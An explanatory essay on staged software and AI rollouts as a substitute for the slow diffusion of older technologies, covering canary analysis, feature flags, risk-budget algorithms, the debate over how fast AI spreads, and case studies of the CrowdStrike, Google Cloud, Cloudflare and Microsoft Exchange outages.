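# Staged rollouts of software and AI as a substitute for slow diffusion

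## What is a staged rollout, and what did slow diffusion do for safety?

A staged rollout is a release that reaches a small group first and widens in steps, with a decision at each step about whether to continue. Some companies call it a "phased rollout" or "staged deployment." It is routine in software, and AI developers have adopted it for many of their releases.

Older technologies seldom needed staged rollouts because their diffusion, or spread through a population over time, was slow. Factories had to build each unit, shops had to sell it, and buyers had to find the money and learn to use it, so faults came to light while the technology still had few users. A company can now release a change to a popular chatbot, along with any faults, to hundreds of millions of people almost at once. Releasing the change in stages deliberately slows its spread.

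### The forms it takes

Google rarely launches anything worldwide all at once. According to Google's *Reliable Product Launches at Scale*, engineers usually install a new server program on a few machines in one data centre, watch it, extend it to the whole data centre, watch it again, and then install it everywhere. The first step is called a canary release, after the birds that miners took underground to warn them of gas. Google's *Canarying Releases* defines it as a partial, time-limited deployment of a change, followed by an evaluation. The part of the service that gets the change is the canary, and the rest is the control. Engineers do this because test environments never quite match live ones, so some defects appear only under real traffic.

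An A/B test uses similar tools, but its purpose is to compare two versions on live users, normally assigned at random, and see which scores better on a chosen measure. The software guide *Canary Release* (2014) advises keeping A/B tests separate from canary releases, partly because an A/B test may need days to gather enough data, while engineers want a canary release to finish in minutes or hours.

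Other forms limit who can use the product. With a waitlist, the company caps the number of new users per day, and it may let each user invite a few friends. In a limited preview, only selected users or organisations have access until general availability, when any customer can have the product on the usual terms. A regional launch starts in one country or area. Google recommends this partly because of capacity, since some of its products drew fifteen times as much launch traffic as their makers had estimated.

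A company can also release the product widely but hold back a capability. Google ships dormant code inside an app and switches it on later from its own servers. It can switch a feature on for a few users first, then for a larger group, usually 1 to 10 percent, and then for everyone. If something goes wrong, engineers switch it off again without replacing the app on every phone. AI companies may also reserve a dangerous capability for users whose identity and purpose they have checked, which is called trusted access.

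The first group of users differs a lot between forms of rollout, and each group will run into different faults. A canary may take a random slice of traffic, a waitlist attracts enthusiasts, and a preview goes to organisations that the maker picked.

### Five things that slow diffusion gave

Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, on Pearl Street in Manhattan, in September 1882, with fewer than a hundred customers. By 1920, about a third of American homes had electricity. Factories were also slow to benefit. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, retells the economic historian Paul A. David's account of how dynamos had little visible effect on productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Pearl Street. Owners gained little from electrifying a factory until they redesigned its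 whole layout around the production line.

Nobody chose this pace for safety, and it kept cheap light and power from millions of people for decades. But it helped safety in five distinct ways.

Slow diffusion kept the number of people exposed to a new technology small at first. Bad electrical wiring in 1883 could burn down only a handful of buildings because few were wired, but the same mistake in every home in the country would have been a national disaster.

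Slow diffusion left time for delayed harms to appear. The insulation on early wiring cracked as it aged, and an inspector could not have predicted this from a new installation.

Engineers could also compare many independent adopters and more than one design. Edison sold direct current, and George Westinghouse sold alternating current from 1886. Factory owners in different industries tried different layouts, and in David's account this experimentation produced the methods that finally worked. If one town's system killed people and the next town's did not, engineers could look for the cause in the differences between them. Software tends to remove this variety. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that when many products rely on one AI model, a single weakness exposes all of them, much as worms spread through the world's near-identical Windows machines in the 2000s.

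Law, insurance, training and custom had time to respond to electricity. After a run of deaths in the late 1880s, New York City forced high-voltage wires underground. Fire insurers backed the testing body that became Underwriters Laboratories in 1894, and the first National Electrical Code followed in 1897, when most Americans still lit their homes with gas or kerosene. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) describes law lagging behind technology as a classic pattern. The code came fifteen years after Pearl Street, but the delay did comparatively little harm because electricity was spreading slowly.

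Finally, people could go back to the old technology. Many houses had light fittings that took both gas and electricity, and a factory could keep its steam engine until the owner trusted electric motors. People lost that option once the gas pipes and the steam engine were gone.

A staged rollout can substitute for slow diffusion only to the extent that it provides these five things. It may provide one very well and another not at all, so an overall judgement of whether a rollout was "careful" is not much use.

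### Learning from use and learning over time

Economists had long used the term "learning by doing" for the skill that manufacturers gain as they make more of a product. In *Inside the Black Box* (1982), the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg added "learning by using": knowledge that people gain only once the product is in use. His main case was aircraft. Designers could calculate how an engine ought to behave, but it took years of airline service to learn how long it lasted and what maintenance it needed. Some of that knowledge went into later designs, and some changed how airlines serviced the planes they already had.

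An airline's experience combines total flying hours with the age of its aircraft. Ten times as many aircraft fly ten times the hours in a year, but each airframe still ages only one year. The difference between the two measures is modest for aircraft, because fleets grow slowly, but enormous for software.

Learning from use is safety knowledge that grows with the number of people, hours or miles exposed. If a fault strikes on average *r* times per hour of use, and *N* people use the software for *t* hours each, they will meet the fault about *r* × *N* × *t* times. In this case, only the total hours of use, *N* × *t*, matter. If a fault strikes once in a million hours, a million people using the software for one hour each should meet it about once, and so should a thousand people using it for a thousand hours each. A company with enough users can therefore accumulate the same hours of use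 in less time.

Learning over time means gaining safety knowledge that takes time to emerge, however many people are exposed. If a harm takes ten years to develop, nobody will have seen it after one year. Mesothelioma, the cancer that asbestos causes, usually appears decades after exposure, so doubling the number of builders who handled asbestos in 1930 would have done little to make the evidence appear sooner. Time alone isn't enough, though, and builders kept using asbestos for decades after doctors had linked it to disease. Institutions also need time to learn. An insurer needs years of claims before it can price a risk, and a court needs a case before it can rule. Users' behavior changes over time too. Someone who checks every answer from a chatbot in the first week may have stopped by the sixth month.

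Delayed harms and institutional responses take time to emerge, so a company cannot learn about them faster by adding users. Keeping the first group small limits the harm each fault can do, but fewer users also encounter fewer faults, so the company learns from use more slowly.

### Trial and error, and errors that nobody can undo

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that risk-taking makes life safer on the whole, and that resilience, by which he meant learning from mistakes how to recover in better shape, usually works better than trying to prevent harm in advance. Reason's *When Safety Becomes Dangerous*, a review of the book, explains that a free society lets very large numbers of people take small steps into the unknown, and that when some of them are harmed, everyone else learns where the hazards are.

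In Wildavsky's view, a long record of use is valuable even when the record is imperfect. Contemporary Thinkers, a reference site, explains in its summary of his work that if a government bans a drug with a slight, well-known toxicity, doctors may switch to one they know much less about. Wildavsky did not soften his argument after the Three Mile Island reactor accident. In *Trial Without Error* (1979), a letter to *American Scientist* dated four days after the accident began, he answered "I think not" to the question of whether the breakdown refuted his thesis that "No Risk is the Highest Risk of All".

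The obvious objection to trial and error is that some mistakes cannot be undone, and a society might not survive to learn from them. Wildavsky agreed that society should sometimes act to prevent large-scale harm, but he distrusted the objection as a general rule. Almost any new substance carries some minute chance of catastrophe, so people who let that chance outweigh everything else would end up forbidding all trials and losing the safety that trials bring.

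That reply works well against a ban on new chemicals. It is a much weaker defence of releasing something to everyone on the same day, because Wildavsky's argument depends on the forays being small and numerous, and a simultaneous worldwide release is a single very large one. Someone who accepts *Searching for Safety* in full therefore has good reason to want the release broken into stages.

Stages only partly answer the objection. They help when people can contain and reverse the early errors. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, cannot call them back, even if few people downloaded them on the first day. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* recommends learning-as-you-go regulation as the default for new technologies, but recommends that regulators specify extreme risks beforehand and use scenarios to plan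 for them. That seems right, because trial and error is a poor way to discover a harm that would leave no chance to try again.

### Do consequential uses of AI still spread slowly?

All this would matter less if AI were still diffusing at the old pace, and Narayanan and Kapoor think it mostly is where the stakes are high. Their Knight First Amendment Institute essay distinguishes inventing AI methods from building products, and both from adoption and diffusion, which are limited by how fast people and organisations can change.

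Their evidence comes from about 50 applications in which institutions use predictions to make decisions about individuals, such as who might reoffend or which child is at risk of maltreatment. Most still used decades-old statistical techniques. They think safety is a major reason, because nobody can foresee every condition in which a complex model will operate. Epic, a maker of hospital software, sold a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in the company's own validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had relied partly on the diagnosis it was supposed to predict. For everyday uses, they cite an August 2024 survey, which found that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours.

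The main reply was *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), which Scott Alexander wrote for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects far faster progress. Alexander objects that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious adopters, when the most aggressive ones will set the pace. A hospital buys a sepsis tool after long meetings and a contract, but a doctor can start using ChatGPT without either. Alexander cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and a survey in which 51 percent of government employees used AI daily or several times a week.

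Narayanan and Kapoor answer in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that such totals combine risky uses with mundane ones like transcribing notes. In an American Medical Association survey, about 12 percent of doctors reported asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before. The difference between 76 and 12 percent probably reflects the questions asked and the doctors sampled more than any change in medicine. All these numbers are now old. Still, Alexander has found a real difference, because the chatbot, unlike the sepsis tool, did not have to get through a hospital's purchasing process.

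A later critique, *AI is not normal technology* (2026), grants that institutions may absorb AI slowly but attributes this to the institutions, not to AI. Slow institutions do not necessarily make AI safer. If a product reaches people through their phones while hospitals, courts and insurers move at their old speed, the response to its faults comes late. The deeper dispute is about self-improving AI, which Alexander expects within two to ten years. Narayanan, in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), defends the original framework "unless and until" such a discontinuity arrives.

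Both sides agree that people now get access to new technology quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that people who took up dial-up internet in the 1990s had often tried it first at work or at a friend's house, and learned to use it while connections were slow and websites few. New AI capabilities arrive all at once, so people no longer have that time to adjust. An organisation's caution still protects people, but only from harms that depend on the organisation adopting AI. Kapoor and Narayanan pointed out in the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology* in May 2026 that an attacker can do damage without waiting for any organisation to adopt the technology. Someone who confides in a chatbot at home doesn't need an employer's approval either. For harms of this kind, the developer's release schedule is one of the few things that can still keep the first group of users small.

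## How does a canary release work?

In a canary release, engineers install a change on a subset of the service, called the canary, and compare it with a control that doesn't have the change. If the canary looks no worse, they widen the release and compare again. Otherwise, they pause the release or roll it back. Engineers at large software companies do this many times a day, and they have published more about it than about any other kind of staged rollout.

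### From the first machine to the last

The hard part of a canary release is comparing the canary machines, which have the change, with control machines, which don't. *Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes the central system that does this at Google. A rollout tool installs the change on some machines, then sends the service a list of canary machines, a list of control machines and a time window. The service needs at least five minutes of data. It runs a set of checks, such as whether the canary crashes significantly more often than the control, and the release fails if any check fails. The service returns only a pass or a fail, because every rollout tool would need its own rule for acting on a probability or confidence score. By 2018 it was evaluating hundreds of thousands of changes a day.

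The checks compare the canary with the control. Davidovič and Beyer phrase the question as "Is the canary meaningfully worse?" An unhealthy canary can therefore pass if the control is just as unhealthy. Because the two groups often share databases and networks, a faulty release can also degrade the control and hide the difference between them. Google advises engineers to check absolute targets too.

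The control also has to be comparable to the canary. In *Canary analysis*, a guide from Google and the navigation company Waze, Davidovich and Chamley recommend starting a fresh copy of the old version at the same time as the canary, on the same number of machines. A server that has been running for days has stored answers to common requests, so a newly started one looks slower even if the code is identical.

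Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* tells engineers to "roll back first and diagnose afterward" when a canary fails, because users would otherwise suffer while engineers looked for the cause. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that most rollouts at Meta reverse automatically after a failed check, while some pause and call an engineer.

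After a release passes the canary stage, it goes out more widely. *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes the order for Microsoft's Azure cloud: a staging environment, a canary, a pilot, a lightly used region, a busier region, one half of the paired regions, then the other half. Gandalf, the system that monitors these rollouts, checks the hour before and after each installation for obvious faults and a 30-day window for faults that take longer to appear.

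People can overrule Gandalf's decision to stop a rollout. In one case it stopped an update to the Azure component that creates virtual machines. The team believed from experience that their update hadn't caused the failures, and the release manager bypassed the stop. Because the rollout had another stage, Gandalf could stop the update again in the pilot regions. This time the team investigated and found that their update was at fault. They had a fix out by the time customers in those regions reported problems.

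Users of Google's Canary Analysis Service have also pushed broken releases after a failed canary. Repeated attempts carry an additional risk, because the service learns which checks usually fail for a given program and discounts them. If an engineer keeps retrying a dangerous release, the service eventually classifies the fault as normal.

### What a bad release costs

Engineers measure the harm from a bad release against an error budget, the amount of failure a service is allowed in a period, which equals one minus its reliability target. Google's *Availability Table* converts a target of 99.9 percent into 43.2 minutes of full outage in a 30-day month. While some of the budget is left, developers may keep launching changes. Once it runs out, they may release only urgent fixes until some of the budget is restored or the month ends. Google uses the budget to settle an ongoing dispute between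 developers, who want to release changes, and reliability engineers, who want to prevent failures.

Suppose a new release fails 20 percent of requests. If 5 percent of traffic goes to the canary, the overall error rate is

0.20 × 0.05 = 0.01, or 1 percent.

If engineers take 30 minutes to notice and roll back, the canary is equivalent to 0.3 minutes of full outage (1 percent of 30), or 0.7 percent of the month's budget. Releasing the same fault to everyone is equivalent to 6 minutes, or 14 percent of the budget. The budget would cover 144 bad canaries a month, but only seven bad global releases.

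The example is Google's, except for the 30 minutes and the monthly budget. Google also assumes that engineers notice the fault equally fast in both cases. That depends on the monitoring, because an overall error rate of 1 percent might pass for ordinary noise. The 20 percent error rate stands out only when engineers plot the two versions separately.

The error budget also measures only unavailability. Google's engineers note that their model leaves out incidents such as a data leak, which might cause no downtime. An error budget suits harms that add up in small amounts and stop when engineers roll back the release.

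### Size, duration and time of day

A canary has to be large enough, and last long enough, to represent the whole service. A little traffic is enough if requests are much alike, but a service with many functions needs more. Davidovich and Chamley recommend at least 50 data points for each metric, which can require a canary of several hours. The pace of releases limits how long a canary can last, since a team that releases 20 times a day cannot watch each one for a week. Google strongly advises against running several canaries at once, because their effects contaminate each other's measurements.

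A smaller canary exposes fewer people to the new version but gives a less precise measurement of its effects. According to *SQR* (Xu, Duan and Huang, 2018), an account of how LinkedIn releases features, the variance of the measured difference is proportional to 1/(*q*(1 − *q*)), where *q* is the share of users who get the new version and the rest form the control group. The variance is lowest when *q* is 50 percent. At 5 percent it is about five times as high, so engineers need roughly five times as many users for the same precision.

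This means a small canary can do more harm than a large one. Xu and colleagues give the example of a feature that lowers revenue by 1 percent. At LinkedIn, testing it on 10 percent of users for two weeks would not reveal the loss, but testing it on 50 percent for two days would. The longer test is also equivalent to 1.4 days of full traffic, compared with 1.0 days for the shorter one. This example involves only a small loss of money, though, and a large canary would be a bad choice for a fault that might corrupt users' files.

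Some defects appear only under heavy load, when many requests compete for the same database, so a canary run in the middle of the night would probably miss them. Google also runs successive stages in different parts of the world, which catches problems tied to the daily rise and fall of traffic.

Some teams skip the control, replace the old version everywhere, and compare the service before and after. Google considers this risky because time is one of the biggest causes of change in the measurements. After a Monday release, for example, engineers would be comparing a working day with a weekend. At Azure, faults in the software containers on more than 200 clusters of machines began before an operating system update and continued after it. Defective firmware caused them, but anyone who had looked only at the hour after the update might have blamed the update. When the control runs at the same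 time as the new version, most such disturbances affect both groups and cancel out.

### Why a dozen metrics at most

A modern service produces hundreds of measurements. Google's engineers advise ranking them by how well they indicate problems that users would notice, and checking only the top few, "perhaps no more than a dozen". For a website, these might be the share of requests that fail and the time a response takes. Processor use is a poorer choice because it can rise without affecting users.

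The main reason to limit the number of metrics is to avoid false alarms. If each metric has a 5 percent chance of raising one, and the metrics are independent, a release with a dozen metrics has a 46 percent chance of at least one false alarm. With a hundred metrics, the chance is over 99 percent. Engineers who see constant false alarms stop investigating them or switch the canary off. LinkedIn watches more than a hundred metrics per experiment, but it applies a statistical correction that requires stronger evidence from each one as the number of metrics grows.

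Engineers must also decide how much change in each metric is acceptable, and revisit that decision as the service evolves. KL and colleagues report that a year's work on this at Meta cut the false positive rate from 12.1 to 2.7 percent. Two senior engineers then classified 500 random failures by hand and found that the figure was only slightly too low. Most teams at Meta had never changed the default check that came with their service, so improving the defaults helped more overall than improving the tools for writing custom checks.

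A metric can also mislead if it covers a longer period than the canary. If a canary lasts 30 minutes and the metric is the number of errors in the past hour, it includes errors from before the canary began.

Engineers check the early stages only for crashes and obvious failures because so little traffic reaches them. Suppose a service normally fails one request in a thousand. If the new version fails 20 percent of requests, engineers will see about 200 failures in the first thousand instead of the usual one. If the failure rate rises from 0.1 to 0.12 percent, they would need hundreds of thousands of requests to tell the change from chance. For this reason, Meta lets its teams switch off some checks on the smallest canaries. Engineers check subtler metrics at later stages, when more people are already using the new version.

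### Worse, or preferred?

A canary release checks whether a change is worse than what it replaces, while an A/B test measures which version users prefer. LinkedIn does both in one release. The first stages are small to limit risk. When the new version reaches 50 percent of users, LinkedIn runs an A/B test for at least a week, partly because a single day's results would overrepresent the heaviest users. Sometimes LinkedIn then keeps about 5 percent of users on the old version for more than a month to learn whether the effect lasts.

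Before LinkedIn adopted this scheme, its staff tended to treat every stage as an A/B test, holding a feature at 5 percent of users for days while they waited for a statistically significant result that was unlikely with such a small group. An average experiment went through four stages of about six days each. Xu and colleagues replayed their automatic rule on 484 past experiments and found that it would have roughly halved the time needed to reach 50 percent of users and stopped 29 percent of the experiments on the way. It's unclear how many of those should have been stopped, since the researchers had no independent record of which features were harmful.

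The rule favors speed. Xu and colleagues set it to accept up to a 20 percent chance of widening an overly risky release, but only a 1 percent chance of wrongly stopping a safe one. If seven days pass without a clear answer, it recommends widening the release. They justify this by saying LinkedIn can identify bad experiments quickly by other means. This approach is reasonable for website changes but would be a bad choice for anything the company could not take back.

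### Feature flags and app stores

Engineers put dormant code behind a feature flag so they can switch it on for some users and not others. Whenever a user reaches that code, the program checks a setting that determines whether it runs the new code or the old. The setting may specify particular users, a country or a percentage of users.

To release a feature to a percentage of users, the software typically uses a fixed formula to turn each user's account number into a number from 0 to 99. At 5 percent, users with numbers 0 to 4 get the feature. The same person therefore sees the same version on every visit, and raising the setting to 10 percent adds people without removing any.

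A changed setting can break a service as badly as new code can, but engineers may forget this because settings are so easy to change. Google's *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering* describes how engineers pushed a change to a caching setting without a canary and disrupted YouTube for 13 minutes.

Phone apps are harder to stage because the software sits on the user's own device. Apple's *Release a version update in phases* sets out a fixed schedule. The update goes to a random 1 percent of users with automatic updates on the first day, then to 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 percent over the next six days. The developer can pause for up to 30 days in total. Anyone can download the new version manually at any time, so the early group is not strictly random.

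Apple's schedule advances unless the developer pauses it, so if nobody is watching, even an update that causes problems for the first 1 percent of users reaches everyone in a week. Pausing stops the update from spreading further but does not remove it from phones that already have it.

### An algorithm that chooses the steps

Apple uses the same percentages whether an update corrects a typo or rewrites a payment system. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (2019) describes a timetable as safe enough for most business cases, and recommends an algorithm based on risk where a company needs tighter control. Li, Mao and Bojinov work out such an algorithm in full in *Balancing Risk and Reward* (2023).

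They begin with a budget for harm. The company picks a measure that it cares about, such as revenue. For each user who gets the new version, the effect is the outcome with the new version minus the outcome with the old. Nobody can observe both for the same person, so the algorithm estimates the missing one from the control. Call the sum of these effects over all the treated users *R*. The company sets the largest loss it will accept, a negative number *B*, and a small probability *δ* of exceeding it. The release must satisfy

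P(*R* > *B*) ≥ 1 − *δ*.

The algorithm then works through the stages:

1. It divides the tolerance *δ* among the stages. With *T* equal stages, each gets 1 − (1 − *δ*)^(1/*T*). For a tolerance of 5 percent over ten stages, that is about 0.5 percent each.
2. Before each stage, it uses the results so far to update its estimate of the average outcome under each version, along with the uncertainty in that estimate.
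3. It finds the largest group for which the predicted chance of overspending the budget stays within the stage's tolerance. This comes down to solving a quadratic equation, so it takes almost no computing time.
4. If no group is small enough to be safe, nobody gets the new version at that stage. The maximum is half of the users, where the comparison is most precise.

The release therefore expands quickly if the feature does well, and shrinks or stops if it does badly. The company can also save part of the budget for later stages. In simulations of a feature that was harmful at first but improved over the stages, this let the release eventually grow faster, because some budget remained when the feature became good.

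Li, Mao and Bojinov tested the risk constraint in 5,000 simulated releases for each of five kinds of data, with ten stages of 500 users and a tolerance of 5 percent. For four kinds, the loss exceeded the budget about 1.2 percent of the time. For the fifth, in which the effect of the new version worsened at every stage, the algorithm failed to keep the risk within the limit. It predicts each stage from the earlier ones, so it repeatedly underestimated the harm. The same problem would arise with any harm that builds up with use.

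The researchers also reconstructed a six-stage release at LinkedIn, using group averages because the individual data were private. One version of the algorithm produced roughly the schedule LinkedIn's data scientists had chosen by hand. The match is only mildly encouraging, because it depends on a budget the researchers selected.

The statistical comparison in a canary release assumes that one user's version does not affect another user's outcome. That is plausible for a new font, but not for a messaging app or for anything that helps one person harm another. Machine learning models are also harder to compare during concept drift, when the world they were trained on is changing. According to *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026), canary methods have had little formal treatment in that setting, where conditions shift during the comparison and the drift may have corrupted the new model itself.

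### Do canaries prevent incidents?

Canary releases at least target a major cause of outages, which is changes to software. Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis*, which draws on thousands of the company's outage reports from 2010 to 2017, attributes 37 percent of outages to new versions of programs, 31 percent to changed settings and 2 percent to hardware. These figures cover only outages that happened, so they don't measure how many others canary releases prevented.

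Davidovich and Chamley report that Waze estimates canary releases can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services, including most of those that affect users. The estimate may well be right, but readers can't check it because the article gives no method or count of incidents. The article also recommends a release tool that Google helped to build.

Li and colleagues at Microsoft report that over eight months in 2018, their system Gandalf caught 155 critical failures in updates to the software that hosts customers' virtual machines. No bad update of this kind caused a high-impact outage, and 99.2 percent of the rollouts Gandalf flagged as suspicious stopped before reaching full production. These are the developers' own figures, and some of the credit belongs to the staging environment, which comes before the canary. The figures also don't show how many of these failures Azure's older,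 simpler monitors would have caught anyway. But Li and colleagues describe some faults that those monitors would probably have missed, including a network update that made machines crash one to three days after installation.

Davidovič and Beyer conclude that Google's Canary Analysis Service has "likely prevented hundreds" of serious outages, and that groups that do not use it have noticeably more. The comparison between groups is weak evidence, since teams that adopt a safety tool early are probably more careful in other ways.

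Davidovič and Beyer acknowledge that it is hard to measure how many outages the service prevents. Their team considered an experiment in which the service would let some releases through even when they failed its checks. They expected no clear signal, because the size of an outage depends on many other things, including luck. Instead they went through reports of large outages and looked for ones that the service could have prevented but did not. From these they learned which features to add and roughly how valuable each would be, but not how many outages the service had already prevented.

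## Why do some software failures still reach everyone at once?

A canary release can catch a fault only if engineers put the faulty change through it and the fault shows up during the comparison. CrowdStrike, Google, Cloudflare and Microsoft all release their programs in stages, and all four have had worldwide outages since 2024. At the first three, the outage was set off by new data or a changed setting that was not released in stages. In Microsoft's November 2026 outage, by contrast, the faulty code had already been running worldwide for more than three months.

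### Old code, new data

CrowdStrike's security program, Falcon, includes a sensor on each customer's computer that runs partly inside the core of Windows, where an error can stop the whole machine. New versions of the sensor go through long tests and a Windows certification programme. Between versions, CrowdStrike sends out small files that describe what an attack looks like. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) classes these files as "configuration data; it is not code". On July 19, 2024, one of them crashed millions of Windows computers (The Hacker News, 2024).

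The underlying mistake dated from February, when a new sensor version defined a type of rule with 21 inputs but the code supplied only 20. Every rule of this type before July accepted anything in the 21st position, so the sensor never had to read it. The July file contained the first rule that needed the 21st input. When the sensor tried to read that input, it went past the end of its list, and Windows crashed.

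According to the company's preliminary review (Publicnow, 2024), the engineers trusted the file because of tests from March, an automatic validator, and the success of similar rules in April. But the validator wrongly assumed that the sensor supplied 21 inputs, and neither the tests nor the earlier rules had used the 21st.

Computers that crashed while starting up could not download a corrected file, so technicians had to repair many of them by hand. About 99 percent of CrowdStrike's sensors were back online by July 29, ten days after the failure. The company now sends each new set of rules to a canary group first and then to successively wider groups, with a waiting period at each step. Customers can also choose when and where to receive new rules.

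Google had a similar failure eleven months later, described in an incident report that its customer Ventrata reposted as *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025). The failure was in Service Control, the program that checks whether each request to Google Cloud is authorised and within the customer's quota. On May 29, 2025, Google added new quota checks and released them region by region without trouble. The new code would run only after a certain kind of policy change, and nobody made one during the rollout. On June 12, a policy with blank fields went into the database, which copied it around the world within seconds. This triggered the new code and crashed Service Control in every region.

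BTW Media (2025) counted more than 50 Google Cloud services disrupted by the outage, and TechRadar's *We know what caused the recent massive Google Cloud outage* (2025) lists Gmail and Spotify among the affected products. Engineers found the cause within ten minutes and had switched off the faulty code everywhere within 40 minutes. Google's status dashboard (2025) lists a total duration of three hours, although some products took longer to recover.

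Google promised to spread such data gradually in future, even where the business wants it to take effect everywhere at once. It also promised to put every change to critical programs behind a feature flag, and wrote that a flag would have let it catch this fault in staging. But a flag might not have exposed the fault. It would have switched the new checks on for a few projects at first, and they would have worked normally until someone tried a policy with blank fields.

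Longer stages for the code would not have helped either company, because the fault could not appear until the data changed. Google's new checks never ran during two weeks of worldwide use, so Google learned nothing about them. A program's behaviour depends on both its code and its data, so engineers who stage only the code test it only with the data that exists at the time.

### A new file every five minutes

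Cloudflare carries traffic for many websites and filters out attacks. It uses a machine learning model to estimate whether a visitor is a bot. The model needs a file listing the traits to consider, and in November 2025 Cloudflare was generating a new version of that file every five minutes and sending it to its whole network.

On November 18, engineers changed the permissions on the database that produced this file. The change made a query return duplicate entries, which doubled the size of the file (Cloudflare, 2025). The file normally held about 60 traits, and the software that routes traffic had room for 200. The new file exceeded that limit, and the software crashed instead of ignoring the file.

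The engineers were introducing the database change gradually, and at first only some of the database machines had it, so each new file was good or bad depending on which machine ran the query. Cloudflare's network failed, recovered and failed again, and the staff suspected an attack. Staging the database change made the fault intermittent and harder to diagnose without limiting the number of people exposed, because the resulting file still went to everyone.

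Errors on Cloudflare's network began at about 11:28 UTC. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and the last services recovered at 17:06. It was Cloudflare's only outage in more than six years to stop most of its core traffic. ThousandEyes (2025), a network monitoring service, lists X, OpenAI and Anthropic among the many services disrupted.

### Why companies build a path around the stages

A defence against a live attack loses value with every hour of delay. When researchers publish a flaw in popular software, a working example of the attack often appears online soon afterwards, and sites are exposed until they have a defence. Cloudflare therefore let its firewall rules skip the usual release stages "by design", as Graham-Cumming (2019) explains in *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019*. The company's programs went first to a location that only employees used, then to some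 non-paying customers, then to three canary locations and finally to the world. That process could take days, whereas a firewall rule usually reached every machine in under three seconds.

Sometimes customers need that speed. In late 2025, researchers disclosed a flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites, that let strangers run their own code on a site's servers. TechInformed (2025) reports that React's developers gave it the maximum severity score of 10. Cloudflare's changelog entry *WAF Release* (2025) records that the company released a rule to block such attacks on December 2.

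Staging the release of a rule in such a case leaves sites exposed to attack for longer. If attackers break into 0.1 percent of unprotected sites per hour and Cloudflare widens the release evenly over a day, the average site waits 12 hours, and attackers break into roughly 1.2 percent of sites before the rule reaches them. If the release takes 20 minutes, the average wait is ten minutes and the share falls to about one site in 6,000. Cloudflare has to weigh the additional break-ins against the chance that the rule itself takes down every site at once.

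A twenty-minute canary would probably have caught the faults that caused Cloudflare's worst outages. In July 2019, November 2025 and December 2025, automated monitoring detected the failure within about three minutes. Google's engineers were investigating their outage within two minutes. Machines that crash or return errors to almost every visitor are easy to spot, even in a small canary. Subtler faults, such as a rule that blocks a few legitimate customers, would take longer to find, and in an emergency it may be right to accept that risk.

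Most of the changes that caused these outages weren't urgent. Cloudflare's 2019 outage came from a minor update to a firewall rule, which the company was running in a mode that observed traffic without blocking any. The rule used up the processing capacity of every machine that handled web traffic, and the service went down for 27 minutes. Google's quota policy, which was unrelated to any attack, spread instantly because quotas apply worldwide and Google wanted every region to have the same figures.

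On December 5, 2025, Cloudflare had an outage while strengthening its defence against the React flaw. Its engineers were letting the firewall inspect larger requests, and they rolled out this change gradually even though it was urgent. An internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size, and they didn't need it just then, so they turned it off through the global configuration system, which has no stages. That setting reached the whole network within about a minute and triggered a bug that had been in the code for years. In its post-mortem, Cloudflare (2025) reports errors on about 28 percent of its web traffic for 25 minutes.

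The fast path exists for urgent changes, but most of the changes sent through it aren't urgent. Once engineers have a tool that can change the whole network in seconds, it's also the easiest way to make routine changes. Cloudflare conceded in *Code Orange* (2025), its recovery plan after the two outages, that such speed is "rarely necessary".

After its 2019 outage, Cloudflare promised to release firewall rules in stages and reserve instant release for active attacks, which seems the right division. But it acknowledged in its 2025 plan that it had not applied its staged process to configuration changes. The safeguards it promised after the November outage were still unfinished when another outage came 17 days later, in December. By May 2026, Cloudflare had built a system that releases configuration changes gradually and reverses them automatically if something breaks, and was using it for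 most internal changes. It had also changed its machines to keep the last working file when they cannot read a new one, which would have prevented the November outage even without staging.

### When conditions change after the rollout

On November 12, 2026, Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organisations, failed around the world. According to *Microsoft Explains 'Cascading Failure' That Caused Global Outlook Outage* (Spiker, 2026), Microsoft had begun rolling out the code at fault in July, and it had run worldwide for more than three months without causing problems.

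The defect made processor cores compete for the same resource, and it did harm only under heavy load. According to Infoblox's *Anatomy of a Cascading Failure* (2026), Microsoft missed it because it ran its load tests on weaker servers, which had fewer cores to compete. Then three conditions coincided: traffic from Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, had moved onto the gateway servers that Exchange used, nearly 14 percent of those servers were out of service, and North American use reached its daily peak. Microsoft's post-incident report (2026) describes this combination as normal, and harmless without the defect.

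As servers failed, their traffic moved to the remaining ones, which failed in turn. Exchange traffic collapsed worldwide in about 20 minutes and was down 84 percent an hour after the outage began. The outage lasted nearly 18 hours, according to Infoblox's traffic data. EconoTimes' *Microsoft Traces Outlook Outage to Gateway Fix and Teams Routing Shift* (2026) reports that Microsoft put it at nearly 24 hours in its preliminary review.

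This failure spread through redirected traffic, so its speed did not depend on how carefully Microsoft had released the code months earlier. A longer rollout would have helped only if the same three conditions had coincided during it. Load tests on servers like those in production would have been more likely to reveal the problem.

The code was also harder to remove because it was old. Microsoft's usual rollback tools and feature flags could not quickly reverse a change made several months earlier, presumably because engineers had since built other changes on top of it, so they had to write an update that restored the old behaviour. Rollbacks offer the most protection just after a release, and this fault appeared long after that.

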